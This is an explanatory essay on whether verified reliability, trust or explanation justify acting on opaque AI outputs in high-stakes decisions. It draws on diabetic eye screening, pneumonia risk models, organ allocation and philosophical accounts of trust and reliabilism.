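# Verified reliability and user trust as grounds for accepting AI in high-stakes decisions

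## What reliability, robustness, reliance and trust mean

People now use AI systems in many high-stakes decisions, where an error can take away someone's life, health, liberty or livelihood. These systems read medical scans, drive cars and score prisoners on how likely they are to reoffend. Anyone who acts on their output needs some justification for doing so, and philosophers, engineers, doctors and lawyers disagree about what that justification should be. Some of the disagreement arises because writers use "reliable", "robust" and "trustworthy" to mean different things, and an argument that works with one meaning can fail with another.

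### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetic retinopathy is damage from diabetes to the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It is a leading cause of blindness in working-age adults. Early treatment prevents most of the vision loss, but finding the condition early is difficult because more than half of patients miss the recommended yearly eye exam, even in rich countries.

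An AI screener moves that examination into an ordinary clinic. A member of staff photographs each retina, and the software returns a result within minutes. If it detects more than mild retinopathy, the patient goes to an eye specialist; otherwise, the patient goes home until the next check. No doctor looks at the photographs before the software returns its result, which is what "autonomous" means in this field, according to the review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. The result is a decision about referral, and the specialist makes the final diagnosis. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised the first such system, IDx-DR, in 2018.

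Clinics have good reasons to want AI screening for diabetic eye disease. *Oman turns to AI to tackle diabetes-related blindness* (Subash, 2026) reports that AI in Oman's national programme has screened more than 43,000 patients, sent about 30% of them on to specialists and cut waiting lists at eye clinics by 87%. *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine [LSHTM], 2026) reports that people who had AI-supported screening were almost twice as likely to attend their follow-up appointments. But shorter waiting lists are no reason to believe a particular result, so a clinic needs some other justification for sending a particular patient home.

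Two rates describe a screener's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials of a screener named AEYE-DS. Most of the paper's authors work for the screener's maker. The trials compared AEYE-DS with the majority verdict of three expert readers who had not seen the screener's results. In the first trial, 12.3% of participants had the disease, sensitivity was 93% and specificity was 91%. For 1,000 patients like those in the trial, the counts would be roughly as follows.

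| Screener's result | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected | 114 | 76 | 190 |
| Not detected | 9 | 801 | 810 |
| Total | 123 | 877 | 1,000 |

The nine patients in the second row are the main concern because they go home with a disease that nobody is treating. They would probably be milder cases, because AEYE-DS caught every participant whose retinopathy had passed a certain grade of severity. The figure of nine is also imprecise. The trial's percentages correspond to 53 detections among just 57 people with the disease, and the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 83% to 97%. In a group of 1,000, that range means between about three and about 21 missed patients.

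Patients will instead want to know how likely their own result is to be right. Of the 190 people with a positive result, 114 (60%) have the disease. Of the 810 with a negative result, 99% are free of it. Both percentages depend on how common the disease is. If only 2% of patients had it, a screener with the same sensitivity and specificity would be right about fewer than one in five of the people it flagged.

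### Reliability and robustness

Reliability is how consistently a system gives correct results for a stated task under stated conditions. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework from the US standards institute NIST, uses a similar definition from an international standard. An item is reliable under that standard if it can "perform as required, without failure", for a given time under given conditions.

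Whether a system is reliable depends on the stated task. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* gives results for a screener named DAIRET in 1,051 patients. DAIRET detected only 59.5% of patients with any retinopathy, but it detected all of those whose disease was severe enough to need a referral. It is therefore poor at finding early disease and apparently good at deciding whom to refer. The second result is less certain because only 25 patients needed a referral, and the confidence interval reaches down to 86%.

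Consistency is separate from average accuracy. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures the consistency of AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks, by running each task several times. If *p* is an agent's success rate on one task, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)², and its overall score is the average over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds at half its tasks and always fails at the other half scores 1, while an agent that succeeds half the time at every task scores 0. Both have an average accuracy of 50%, but people can learn which tasks not to give the first agent, whereas they can't predict when the second will fail. Consistency is not enough by itself, because a retinal screener that cleared everybody would be perfectly consistent and would miss all 123 patients with the disease.

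Robustness is how far performance holds when inputs, users, places or times change in specified ways. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues tested a modest change by having three novices photograph the same patients. Results agreed across operators 98% of the time with a desktop camera and 95% with a handheld one. Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues (2026), in *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, tested a different screener, RetinaLyze, in ten Danish general practices. It flagged 14 of the 19 images from eyes with retinopathy, a sensitivity of 74%, though 19 images are too few for a firm conclusion. Its failure to recognise poor photographs is harder to dismiss. RetinaLyze can warn that a photograph is too poor to analyse, but it gave that warning for none of the 18.6% of photographs that human experts judged ungradable.

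A system can also score lower in a new setting without having become less reliable. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the trial behind the authorisation of IDx-DR, which had a sensitivity of 87% in primary care clinics. An almost identical system had reached 97% in the laboratory. Some of that gap probably arose because clinic staff with four hours' training took worse photographs than professionals. Some of it arose because the clinical trial used a stricter standard. Its experts judged from stereo photographs that covered more than twice as much of the retina as the system's own images, while the laboratory experts had only the images given to the software. The laboratory test was to that extent too easy, so this part of the gap does not show that the system had become worse.

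Rabanser and colleagues treat robustness as one component of reliability, alongside consistency, predictability (whether a system's stated confidence matches its success rate) and safety (how bad the failures are). NIST defines robustness separately from reliability. The separate definition is more useful for this subject because a system can be entirely reliable under the conditions it was tested in but fragile everywhere else, and much of the dispute concerns that possibility.

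### Reliance and trust

Reliance is acting on the expectation that a system will perform, regardless of how one feels about the system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* summarises the philosopher Richard Holton's view that to rely on something is to plan around the supposition that it will happen. Reliance in this sense does not require certainty. A clinic that sends 810 patients home relies on its screener even though it can calculate that about nine of them are ill.

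Most philosophers think trust is reliance plus something more, and their main evidence is how people react when things go wrong. A driver whose car won't start is disappointed, while someone whose friend gives away a secret feels betrayed and can fairly demand an explanation or an apology. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, use both cases to argue that it would be odd to expect loyalty from a lamp or an apology from a car. People who say they "trust" their cars are describing reliance.

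It is an open question what this further element is. Annette Baier, in *Trust*, her Tanner Lectures, includes in trust a belief in the other person's goodwill as well as their competence. This explains betrayal rather well, since a friend who reveals a secret turns out not to care as one had supposed. But people trust strangers without supposing that the strangers wish them well, so a belief in goodwill seems unnecessary for trust. Relying on goodwill also seems insufficient, because a confidence trickster relies on the victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Karen Jones tried to repair the account by adding an expectation that the trusted person will respond favourably to the thought that someone is counting on them. She later abandoned the goodwill theory. If goodwill means friendly feeling, the theory leaves out too many cases of trust, and if it covers any decent motive, the theory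 no longer explains anything.

Katherine Hawley dropped motives from the account. On her view, to trust people to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it, for whatever reason. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* uses the example of a person who reliably brings too much lunch to work. A colleague might come to count on the leftovers, but the person has no commitment to provide them, so a day without leftovers would be a disappointment but not a betrayal. This seems right, and the account also covers trust between strangers. But Andrew Kirton offers the counterexample of a sailor from a sunken ship who trusted his rescuers to ignore their commitment to save the officers first, and who felt betrayed when they kept to it. If that was trust, then we can trust people to do things they have no commitment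 to do.

The difference between the two accounts matters in the clinic. Software has no obvious goodwill, and whether an AI system can be an object of trust at all is disputed. Commitments are easier to find, at least among the people involved. The manufacturer has made promises about its product, and the doctor has a duty of care. A patient whose retinopathy was missed might reasonably be disappointed in the screening software and feel betrayed by a doctor who knew that the photographs were blurred.

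### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude held by the person who trusts. Trustworthiness is the set of properties that make a person or system deserve trust, whether or not anyone gives it. Either can occur without the other. Durán and Pozzi's example of trust without trustworthiness is Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for more than 20 years without a medical qualification. Her patients very likely trusted her, because they did not know she was unqualified. Prejudice produces the opposite case, when people refuse to believe an honest and competent speaker because of that speaker's race or sex.

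*The Importance of Distrust in AI* (Peters and Visser, 2023) cites research finding that a user's expertise, personality and culture all affect trust in a system, though none of these is a property of the system. Two doctors can therefore trust the same screener, with the same error rates, to very different degrees. People have to achieve calibrated trust, which is high where a system is reliable and low where it is not, because good engineering does not produce it automatically.

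Reliability is clearly part of trustworthiness. NIST calls it a necessary condition, along with others such as safety, security, accountability, privacy and fairness. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, likewise treat reliability as the engineering core of a broader idea. Durán and Pozzi argue that reliability is not sufficient, using the example of a neural network that predicts from facial features who is a criminal, with a reported accuracy of 95%. Even if that figure is correct, a judge who sent someone to prison because of the curve of their mouth would gravely wrong that person, and higher accuracy would not change this. It is less clear whether the example applies to medicine, since a retinal photograph is at least the right kind of evidence for a diagnosis.

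### Opaque systems and explanations

A system is opaque, or a "black box", when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Deep neural networks are the standard example. They involve too many quantities for anyone to stop one mid-calculation, describe its full state and work out its next step. Durán and Pozzi list other sources of opacity. A company may keep its methods secret (the source code of IDx-DR is not available), and the quantities inside a model may not correspond to anything people have a name for. Opacity also depends on who is trying to understand the system. Ferrario and Hatherley describe clinicians who could in principle read a system's technical documentation but have no realistic chance of doing so during acute care.

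One remedy is an interpretable model, which is simple enough for people to follow how it reaches each output. RetinaLyze is partly interpretable. It circles each red lesion it finds and counts the circles. No circles means a green result, a few mean yellow, and more than three mean red. A nurse can check the circles and the count, but not how the software recognised a lesion. The rule is also simple enough for a specialist to see at once that it does not count fatty deposits or newly grown blood vessels, which are signs of the disease too.

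A post-hoc explanation uses a second method to account for an opaque system's output afterwards, without changing the system. The best-known method, LIME, fits a simple model to the opaque system's behaviour on cases close to the one being explained. If the system predicts that a patient has flu, LIME might list sneezing and headache as counting towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue as counting against it. An interpretable model provides something similar, but the steps people follow in it are the ones that produced the result. LIME's list comes from an approximation of the opaque system, so it can be wrong about that system even when it seems sensible to a doctor.

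### Four answers for the clinic

There are four main views of what would entitle the clinic to act on the screener's result. The first is that verified reliability is enough. This means that people other than the user can inspect the tests, trials and monitoring, and that performance holds up when conditions change. The second is that staff should come to trust the screener by working with it for months and learning where it goes wrong. The third is that nobody should act on a result in so serious a matter without being able to understand how the system reached it. The fourth is that it depends on the institution around the software, on whether patients can challenge a result and have it changed, and whether an identifiable person or body must answer for patients sent home with the disease.

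## The view that tested performance is enough

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that doctors may rely on an AI system nobody can explain, provided tests have shown how well it works. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 papers on the question. They found no consensus and no trend towards one, and London was the leading figure among those who consider explanations unnecessary.

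Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, calls a precise version of this position the Validation View. On this view, a clinician may justifiably use an opaque system's output if the system has met the safety and reliability standards that apply to drugs and medical devices. Holm thinks this is sometimes true but not a general rule.

### Bridges and medicines

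London begins with structural engineering, a profession in which explanation is rightly valued. A structural engineer knows which properties of a site and its materials matter, can calculate how a bridge will behave under a given load, and can tell a non-engineer why one design is safer than another. With that explanation, other people can judge the decision, hold the engineer responsible for avoidable mistakes, and see that the engineer isn't simply imposing a preference.

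Deep learning offers little of this. The system learns statistical associations from past cases, without a theory of the disease from its designers, and people can't follow how it combines those associations. Even when people can see an association, they may learn very little from it. One system associated a negative cocaine test with a higher chance that a patient would return to hospital, but a doctor can't tell from this what to do for that patient.

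London argues that this defect is usually less serious for doctors than for engineers. Engineers can rely on their explanations because they know the relevant causes almost completely, whereas medical knowledge of causes is patchy. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Evidence that patients benefit justifies prescribing such drugs. A randomised trial, which assigns patients to treatments by chance, can show that a treatment causes an improvement without showing how.

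Aspirin and lithium suggest that doctors can manage without an explanation. London's other cases suggest that a plausible explanation can do harm:

- Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer, on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. A series of trials showed that the theory was false.
- Oncologists treated end-stage breast cancer with very high doses of chemotherapy, followed by a transplant of the patient's own bone marrow. A theory of how the drugs acted lay behind this practice, and trials refuted it too.
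- Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease. The Carotene and Retinol Efficacy Trial gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. The researchers stopped it early because these participants had more cancer and a higher death rate than the comparison group.

London's examples are failed theories, and the general record of drug development also supports him. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and half of those that reach the large final trials fail there. Most of the failed drugs presumably had a respectable scientific rationale. Theory is still useful, since without it researchers would hardly know which drugs to try, but London argues that it can't replace the trial.

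He adds that doctors are opaque too. When a patient is older or sicker than the people in the trials, the doctor has to make a judgement, and other doctors with the same facts might judge differently. Doctors can give reasons if asked, but those reasons may be rationalisations that had no part in the decision.

London therefore calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". The retinal screener in the earlier example missed nine of the 123 patients with the disease. A simpler model that detected only 85% of cases would miss about 18. The clinic's staff could follow how that model worked, but they would tell about nine more people with the disease that they were fine. London has no objection to a simple model that performs equally well. How often people must choose between simplicity and accuracy is a separate dispute.

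### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known case against London's view comes from a mid-1990s project described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). The project compared methods of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that weights each feature of the patient and adds up the results. The score is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing would score 0.5.

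A third method was less accurate but produced rules that people could read. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their death rate below that of other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the care that was keeping them alive.

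The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowered risk, and they knew several ways to correct this. They rejected the networks anyway because they couldn't tell what else might need correcting. If pregnant women had also received especially intensive treatment, for example, a network might recommend sending them home too. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same thing about asthma, but they could see the weight and change it.

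Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues applied a newer interpretable method to data on 14,199 pneumonia patients. The method graphs how each feature, and a few pairs of features, affect risk. It scored 0.857, slightly better than the 0.843 for logistic regression, and the asthma pattern appeared again. The graphs also showed two patterns that the original study had missed, in which chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to protect patients. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care.

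London replies that people used the data to answer the wrong question. The records could show who was likely to die given the usual treatment, and the model was right about asthma in that respect, but hospitals wanted to know who would die without that treatment. He proposes working out which question a dataset can be used to answer, testing the system on that question and restricting its use accordingly. He also warns that a readable model may encourage people to mistake its associations for causes.

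This diagnosis seems right, since logistic regression is simple and made the same mistake, but it doesn't explain how anyone would have found the mistake. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 20% would die at home. The model predicts 5%. Testers who check this against more hospital records will find it correct, because those patients also had intensive care. The prediction will also match data from other hospitals if their doctors follow the same practice. Caruana (2017) argued in a talk that even an excellent score on data from a million patients would not make a model safe to use, and that experts must first be able to understand and edit it.

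London notes that fuller records of treatment would let even a simple system learn the danger of untreated asthma. It could learn this only if the records included enough asthmatic patients who went without intensive care. Otherwise the error would be discovered in a trial where the model decided who went home, and some of the participants might die. The 1990s project was planning a clinical trial, and its researchers left the neural networks out of it to protect patients. London could answer that thinking carefully about where the records came from would have been enough to find the error. That may be true for asthma, but nobody in the original study noticed the problem with chest pain.

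### What London requires instead of an explanation

London's requirements resemble those for drug approval. Regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, and he wants developers to specify the decisions for which an AI system is suitable. Regulators should discourage likely uses that nobody has tested. During development, the system has to perform well on several datasets that reflect the variety of real clinics, and developers should look for the conditions under which it becomes inaccurate. Before clinics adopt it, a prospective trial, which follows new patients instead of using old records, should compare it with standard care on outcomes that matter to patients. Audits should continue after adoption because clinical practice changes.

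This is a demanding list. London cites the IDx-DR trial to support it, but that trial did not test whether patients kept more of their sight than under standard care. Genin and Grote (2021), in *Randomised Controlled Trials in Medical AI*, note that most studies of medical AI had taken place outside clinics, using past data, and that only a handful of randomised trials existed. Anyone who accepts London's view must therefore withhold approval from many systems, including some that are probably accurate.

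The list also addresses an objection quoted by Blackman and Veerapen, that accurate predictions don't necessarily make patients healthier, because doctors respond differently to software than to their own judgement. A trial of patients' outcomes tests the software and the doctors together. If a less accurate system led to better outcomes because doctors understood it, that system would be better by London's own standard. He gives more importance to the prospective trial than to accuracy, although people often summarise his view as "accuracy over explainability".

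London thinks these requirements also protect people from arbitrary power. He draws on the idea of freedom as non-domination, according to which people are free when nobody can interfere with them arbitrarily. An opaque system threatens this freedom because experts could use it to impose their own preferences without anyone noticing. London would limit each system to tasks for which tests have established its accuracy. If a clinic used a diabetic retinopathy screener to rule out glaucoma, which nobody had tested it for, outsiders could see that the clinic had broken the rules even if they didn't know how the software worked.

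This gives some protection, but less than the bridge engineer could offer. It lets the public judge the policy of using a system, but a patient whom the system wrongly sent home learns only that its error rate was acceptable. It also leaves open who should answer for the mistake. Bleher and Braun (2022) point out in *Diffused responsibility* that developers, hospitals and individual doctors could all be held responsible, and that in the worst case nobody takes responsibility. A designated use helps to identify who is at fault when somebody has ignored it, but helps much less when everyone has followed the rules and the patient is still one of the nine.

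### How far software resembles a drug

Ratti and Zuchowski (2026) argue in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* that the comparison with drugs is really between two processes, developing a treatment and building an AI system. Both rely on associations, with little theory and considerable opacity. Trials have managed the resulting risks in medicine. That doesn't guarantee they will do the same in AI, but the comparison gives researchers a good reason to build a similar process and see whether it works. This is a weaker conclusion than saying that tested AI is as safe as a tested drug.

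Unlike a tablet, which has the same contents in every hospital, a program performs differently depending on the local cameras, lighting and records. Blackman and Veerapen cite a retinopathy model that surpassed expert ophthalmologists during training but couldn't grade many photographs from a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting. *Implementation of AI in Precision Medicine* (2025) likewise reports that models trained at one institution performed inconsistently at others.

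Blackman and Veerapen reply that such failures reflect the quality of the algorithm and its training data, and that an explanation of each output wouldn't prevent them. Doctors can compare a patient with the people in the training data, as they can with the participants in a drug trial. This works for age or ethnicity, but less well for what Ratti and Zuchowski call shortcuts, such as when an image classifier relies on a non-medical detail that happened to accompany the disease in its training images. Doctors don't know to check for that detail, and people usually discover the shortcut only after the system starts making mistakes. Software therefore probably needs more local testing than drugs do. *Ethics of AI in Medicine*, which agrees with London that justification doesn't require explanation, concedes that explanations help people predict when something will work.

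Software also changes. According to Kourounis, Gilbert and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, regulators currently authorise a "locked" model, whose performance is fixed at release, and review later updates. The comparison with drugs still holds for a locked model, as long as everyone remembers which version the trial tested. It is harder to apply to a system that keeps learning from new patients, because the system in use next year will not be the one in the trial. Kourounis and colleagues call the regulation of such systems an unresolved challenge.

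*Black-box assisted medical decisions* argues that physicians should avoid straightforward uses of opaque AI, and treats London's comparison with lithium as the best objection to that conclusion. But the most serious difference between lithium and AI, pointed out by a critic whom Blackman and Veerapen quote, is that doctors who don't know how lithium works still know why they are prescribing it to a particular patient. A doctor who follows an AI recommendation may not know why that treatment was chosen for the patient.

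How much this matters depends on what the system does. A retinal screener reports a familiar condition, and a specialist can check whether a patient it flags has it. Holm discusses a harder example from Bjerring and Busch, in which an opaque system ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. She can't learn from the system's general accuracy why this would be better for her than a less drastic treatment. Validated estimates of her survival under each option would help, even without an explanation, but a ranking alone gives her very little to discuss with her doctor.

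### Sentencing, credit and scarce organs

London writes about medicine, but his premise that causal knowledge is incomplete also applies to criminal justice and lending. Judges don't fully understand why people reoffend, nor do lenders fully understand why people default. If the premise were enough by itself, courts and banks could use opaque scores that had passed suitable tests.

It is hard to decide what the tests should measure. A patient and a clinic mostly want the same thing, so they can agree on what would count as success. A lender wants to avoid bad loans, but a rejected applicant has no obvious reason to accept the lender's losses as the measure of a fair decision. In sentencing, judges must also consider what the offender deserves, which they cannot determine from a prediction.

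Some outcomes are also missing. A lender doesn't learn whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, and a court doesn't learn what a prisoner would have done if free. The pneumonia records likewise didn't show what would have happened to asthmatic patients at home. Such outcomes would be harder to learn in the courts, where few people would accept an experiment that released prisoners at random.

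Similar difficulties arise within medicine when patients compete for treatment. In *“Just” accuracy?*, Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022) reply to London with the example of donated livers. Most countries give priority to the patients most likely to die while waiting, and commonly estimate that risk from three measurements. A British system uses 28 characteristics of donors and recipients. Neural networks can predict transplant outcomes more accurately, but they don't show how much each characteristic counted. Even if developers leave out ethnicity or place of residence, a combination of clinical measurements may reintroduce it. A patient who loses a place on the list may die as a result, and could reasonably ask for the reasons for the decision.

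Rueda and colleagues accept that accuracy matters here, because a badly matched liver is wasted. They would tolerate an opaque system in some circumstances, such as when there are enough livers for every compatible patient. They also cite research with citizens' juries, in which most jurors preferred accuracy to explanation for kidney transplants but explanation to accuracy in criminal justice. A jury can't settle an ethical question, but most of these jurors would evidently accept London's priorities for transplants but not in criminal justice.

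### Support for the view since 2019

The 2026 position statement of the European Society for Organ Transplantation, by Kourounis and colleagues, comes close to London's view in the same field that Rueda and colleagues chose for their objection. It says that trust should rest on "performance, not promise". The society wants developers to report results for different groups of patients, and it expects evidence of better outcomes than current practice to be the most convincing basis for trust. It thinks explanations also need testing, because they can make clinicians overconfident when a system is wrong. The working group, which included patients, reached agreement through discussion without a formal vote. The statement is therefore evidence of professional opinion, but the case for the view still depends on the arguments.

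Some hospital staff hold a similar view. McLennan, Fiske and Celi (2024), in *Building a house without foundations?*, interviewed 59 intensive-care professionals from 24 countries. Some considered explanations essential, but most cared far more about evidence that a system was safe and helpful. One doctor said that anaesthetists already use monitors whose algorithms are patented and unknown to them. The sample was not random, and the vast majority of participants were not using AI at work, so their opinions were largely about a hypothetical choice.

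London's argument still matters for chatbots that write out their reasoning, because the written steps may not represent the process that produced the answer. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) make this point in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* and recommend actively discouraging people from asking a model for its reasons. This leaves testing as the better guide, though it doesn't show that testing is enough. Lack and colleagues also consider the existing evidence that AI outperforms clinicians inadequate.

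Many of London's allies defend a narrower view than his. Da Silva defends rigorously tested but unexplainable AI for at least the lower-risk uses in health. Blackman and Veerapen see no general need for explanations when a system advises a clinician, but they find the case against *autonomous* opaque systems compelling. Kourounis and colleagues say that AI should augment human expertise, not replace it. London's own requirements don't include this condition. The difference matters for the eye clinic, where the software decides who goes home before any doctor has looked at the photographs.

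## How a reliable process can justify belief in an output nobody can explain

London's argument starts from what doctors already do, such as prescribing lithium without knowing how it works. A sceptic could reply that doctors are less careful than they should be, so London's allies need a reason why a good record justifies belief. A theory of knowledge called process reliabilism offers one, and the philosopher Juan Durán has been adapting it to computers since 2013. His version, computational reliabilism, holds that belief in an output is justified if a reliable algorithm produced it, even an opaque one.

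### From espresso machines to algorithms

Under process reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, a belief is justified if it results from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, even if the process sometimes fails. Looking at something in good light is a reliable process in this sense, unlike guessing. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, quote Goldman's comparison with an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, tomorrow's cup will probably be good too, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine is luck.

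Reliabilism doesn't require a believer to know that the process is reliable. A child who sees a dog can be justified in believing that a dog is there without knowing anything about optics. This makes the theory attractive for opaque systems. The philosopher Paul Humphreys pointed out that no human can examine every step of a large computation. If justification required such an examination, nobody could justifiably believe the result of a complex computer simulation. Durán and Formanek replied that researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if it yields trustworthy results most of the time.

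They made one change to Goldman's theory. Researchers can believe a result without following the computation, but if they call the method reliable, they must give reasons. Durán and Formanek list four sources of such reasons:

- verification and validation, which check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements;
- robustness analysis, which checks whether differently built models give the same result;
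- the history of successful and failed uses of similar methods;
- expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak by itself because experts can be idiosyncratic.

These sources must be reliable too, and Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where the chain of justification ends.

Durán and Jongsma (2021) applied the theory to medicine in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* They imagine an opaque system that calculates chemotherapy doses. Hospital staff are justified in believing that a dose is right because the system is usually right, although Durán and Jongsma add that a justified belief does not by itself morally justify giving the dose.

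### Two definitions of justified belief

Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, defines his theory against its main rival. In slightly simplified form, the two definitions are:

- Transparency: a person is justified in believing an output just in case someone has shown, directly or indirectly, the path by which the algorithm reached it, and the person has reasons to believe that this was the path.
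- Reliability: a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithmic system generated it. A reliable system produces outputs that are true, or scientifically valid, most of the time. To achieve this, people must have specified, coded, implemented and maintained it in line with a range of "reliability indicators".

Durán's main example is BenevolentAI, a system that searched biomedical data and proposed baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for Covid-19. A defender of transparency would justify belief in this proposal by pointing to the system's graph of diseases, genes and drugs, in which baricitinib blocks a protein that helps the virus enter cells. Durán would point to the quality of the data, the search method's track record and what other scientists concluded about the drug. He and Jongsma also object that the tools for showing how an algorithm reached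 its output are often opaque themselves.

Durán uses "most of the time" to mean how often the system would be right over an appropriate range of cases, including new ones. Nobody can observe this directly, so people have to infer it, and the indicators are supposed to help them.

### Three types of reliability indicator

Durán's first type of indicator is technical performance, which includes accuracy, error rates and the handling of data. For example, if a system predicts how a disease will progress, developers can compare its predictions with the records of earlier patients who had the same form of the disease. Indicators can also count against a system, as with the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients overdoses because of software faults its makers' testing had missed. Its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup mechanism to protect patients if the software failed.

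The second type, computer-based scientific practice, concerns how well developers have built a field's concepts and theories into the system. BenevolentAI does well here because its developers drew on accepted knowledge about genes, drugs and how disease damages cells. Choosing a concept can be difficult even when programming it is easy. For example, developers can define "healthy" as having statistically normal measurements, but some patients would reject that definition.

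The third type is the social construction of reliability, which means the debate, replication and criticism through which a community accepts or rejects a system's outputs. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025), an earlier version of the same chapter, reports that after BenevolentAI's researchers proposed baricitinib, other scientists warned that it could weaken the body's defences against viruses. This would be especially dangerous for patients with poor immunity. The researchers largely accepted this limit on the drug's use, and further laboratory work supported their proposal for other patients.

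Durán thinks good technical performance is necessary but not sufficient for reliability, even when developers have also built in the right science. He cites the pneumonia model that rated asthmatic patients as low-risk. Its predictions were statistically accurate, but doctors assumed it was comparing patients who received the same care. On his account, this mismatch made the system unreliable for the doctors.

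### The face classifier

Durán's test case is the face-reading network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to separate "criminals" from "non-criminals". They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of people without convictions and the rest of people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. The network relied on features such as the distance between the eyes and the curve of the mouth.

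The network scored 0.954 on the ranking measure used in the pneumonia study. This score describes how well it ranks pairs of photographs, one from each group. Durán reads it as the share of faces classified correctly, about 95%, but that share is a different number and depends on where the network's users set the cut-off.

Wu and Zhang tested whether the network had merely memorised the photographs by assigning the labels at random and retraining it. Accuracy fell to 48%, about what guessing would achieve. They also changed the network's design and retrained it on the real labels, and it did as well as before. They concluded that they had found a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals".

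Durán denies that any of this justifies believing that a particular person is a criminal. He points out that Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the planets' positions well but was wrong about how they moved. Developers can also manufacture high accuracy by choosing convenient data and settings. Durán has no evidence that Wu and Zhang did so, but he doubts that the score would be as high on a larger and more varied set of photographs. His main objection is that the network has no concept of crime beyond its two labels. What counts as a crime depends on the law, and explanations of why people commit crimes draw on economics, psychology and sociology. Durán calls work that ignores such knowledge "just a bunch of data analysis".

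The random-label test is good evidence that the real labels correlate with something in the photographs, but that something may not be the face. For example, if the photographs of the two groups came from different sources, the network could have learned to tell the sources apart. Wu and Zhang tried to rule out lighting, angle and clothing, but they could only rule out differences they had thought of.

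### Whether Durán needs more than reliability

Durán says that Wu and Zhang have no justification for believing the classifier's outputs, however accurate it is. This seems right, but it is hard to derive from his definition. If the classifier were correct about 95% of the people in an appropriate range, its outputs would be true most of the time, and belief in them would seem to be justified under that definition.

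He could treat the indicators purely as evidence of reliability. The lack of any good theory connecting faces with crime would then be a reason to expect the network to fail on new photographs. This is still reliabilism, but he would have to change his mind if the network passed enough tests on new photographs. Alternatively, he could treat the indicators as part of what makes a belief justified, so that a network with no connection to criminology could never qualify. This supports his verdict, but it makes justification depend partly on having the right kind of reasons, which reliabilism was supposed to avoid. The words "to achieve this" in his definition suggest that the indicators are a means to reliability, but his verdict on the classifier requires them to be part of the justification itself.

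Durán allows an exception for systems that have no scientific theory built into them. Their outputs can become justified later, if clinical trials support them and they fit what scientists already know. This brings him close to London's view of lithium. It also makes the objection to the face classifier less fundamental, since it would then be that nobody has properly checked the classifier's outputs.

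A strict reliabilist has a better argument against the classifier, at least when police use it on the general public. Suppose it sorts 95% of each group correctly. About 40% of the people in Wu and Zhang's photographs were "criminals", so more than nine in ten of those it flagged would be correctly identified. But if police used it on 1,000 people, of whom ten were criminals, it would flag nine or ten of the criminals and about 50 innocent people, so roughly five in six of those flagged would be innocent. Believing that the people it flags are criminals would then be an unreliable process by Goldman's own standard, regardless of what criminologists say about faces.

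This argument doesn't cover every use. If 40% of a group of suspects were guilty, the accusations would again be mostly true, but imprisoning people on such evidence would still be wrong. That is a moral objection, which a theory of justified belief doesn't have to explain.

### Alvarado's challenges and the incomplete list

Alvarado (2024) raises three challenges in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*. One is about how justification passes from the indicators to the output, and which properties make a system reliable. A careful team using a respected method can still build a bad system. Durán declines to say how an indicator confers reliability, but he draws a comparison with microscopes, which people consider reliable because the makers applied the laws of optics, the users know what they are looking at, and other scientists can judge the users' reports.

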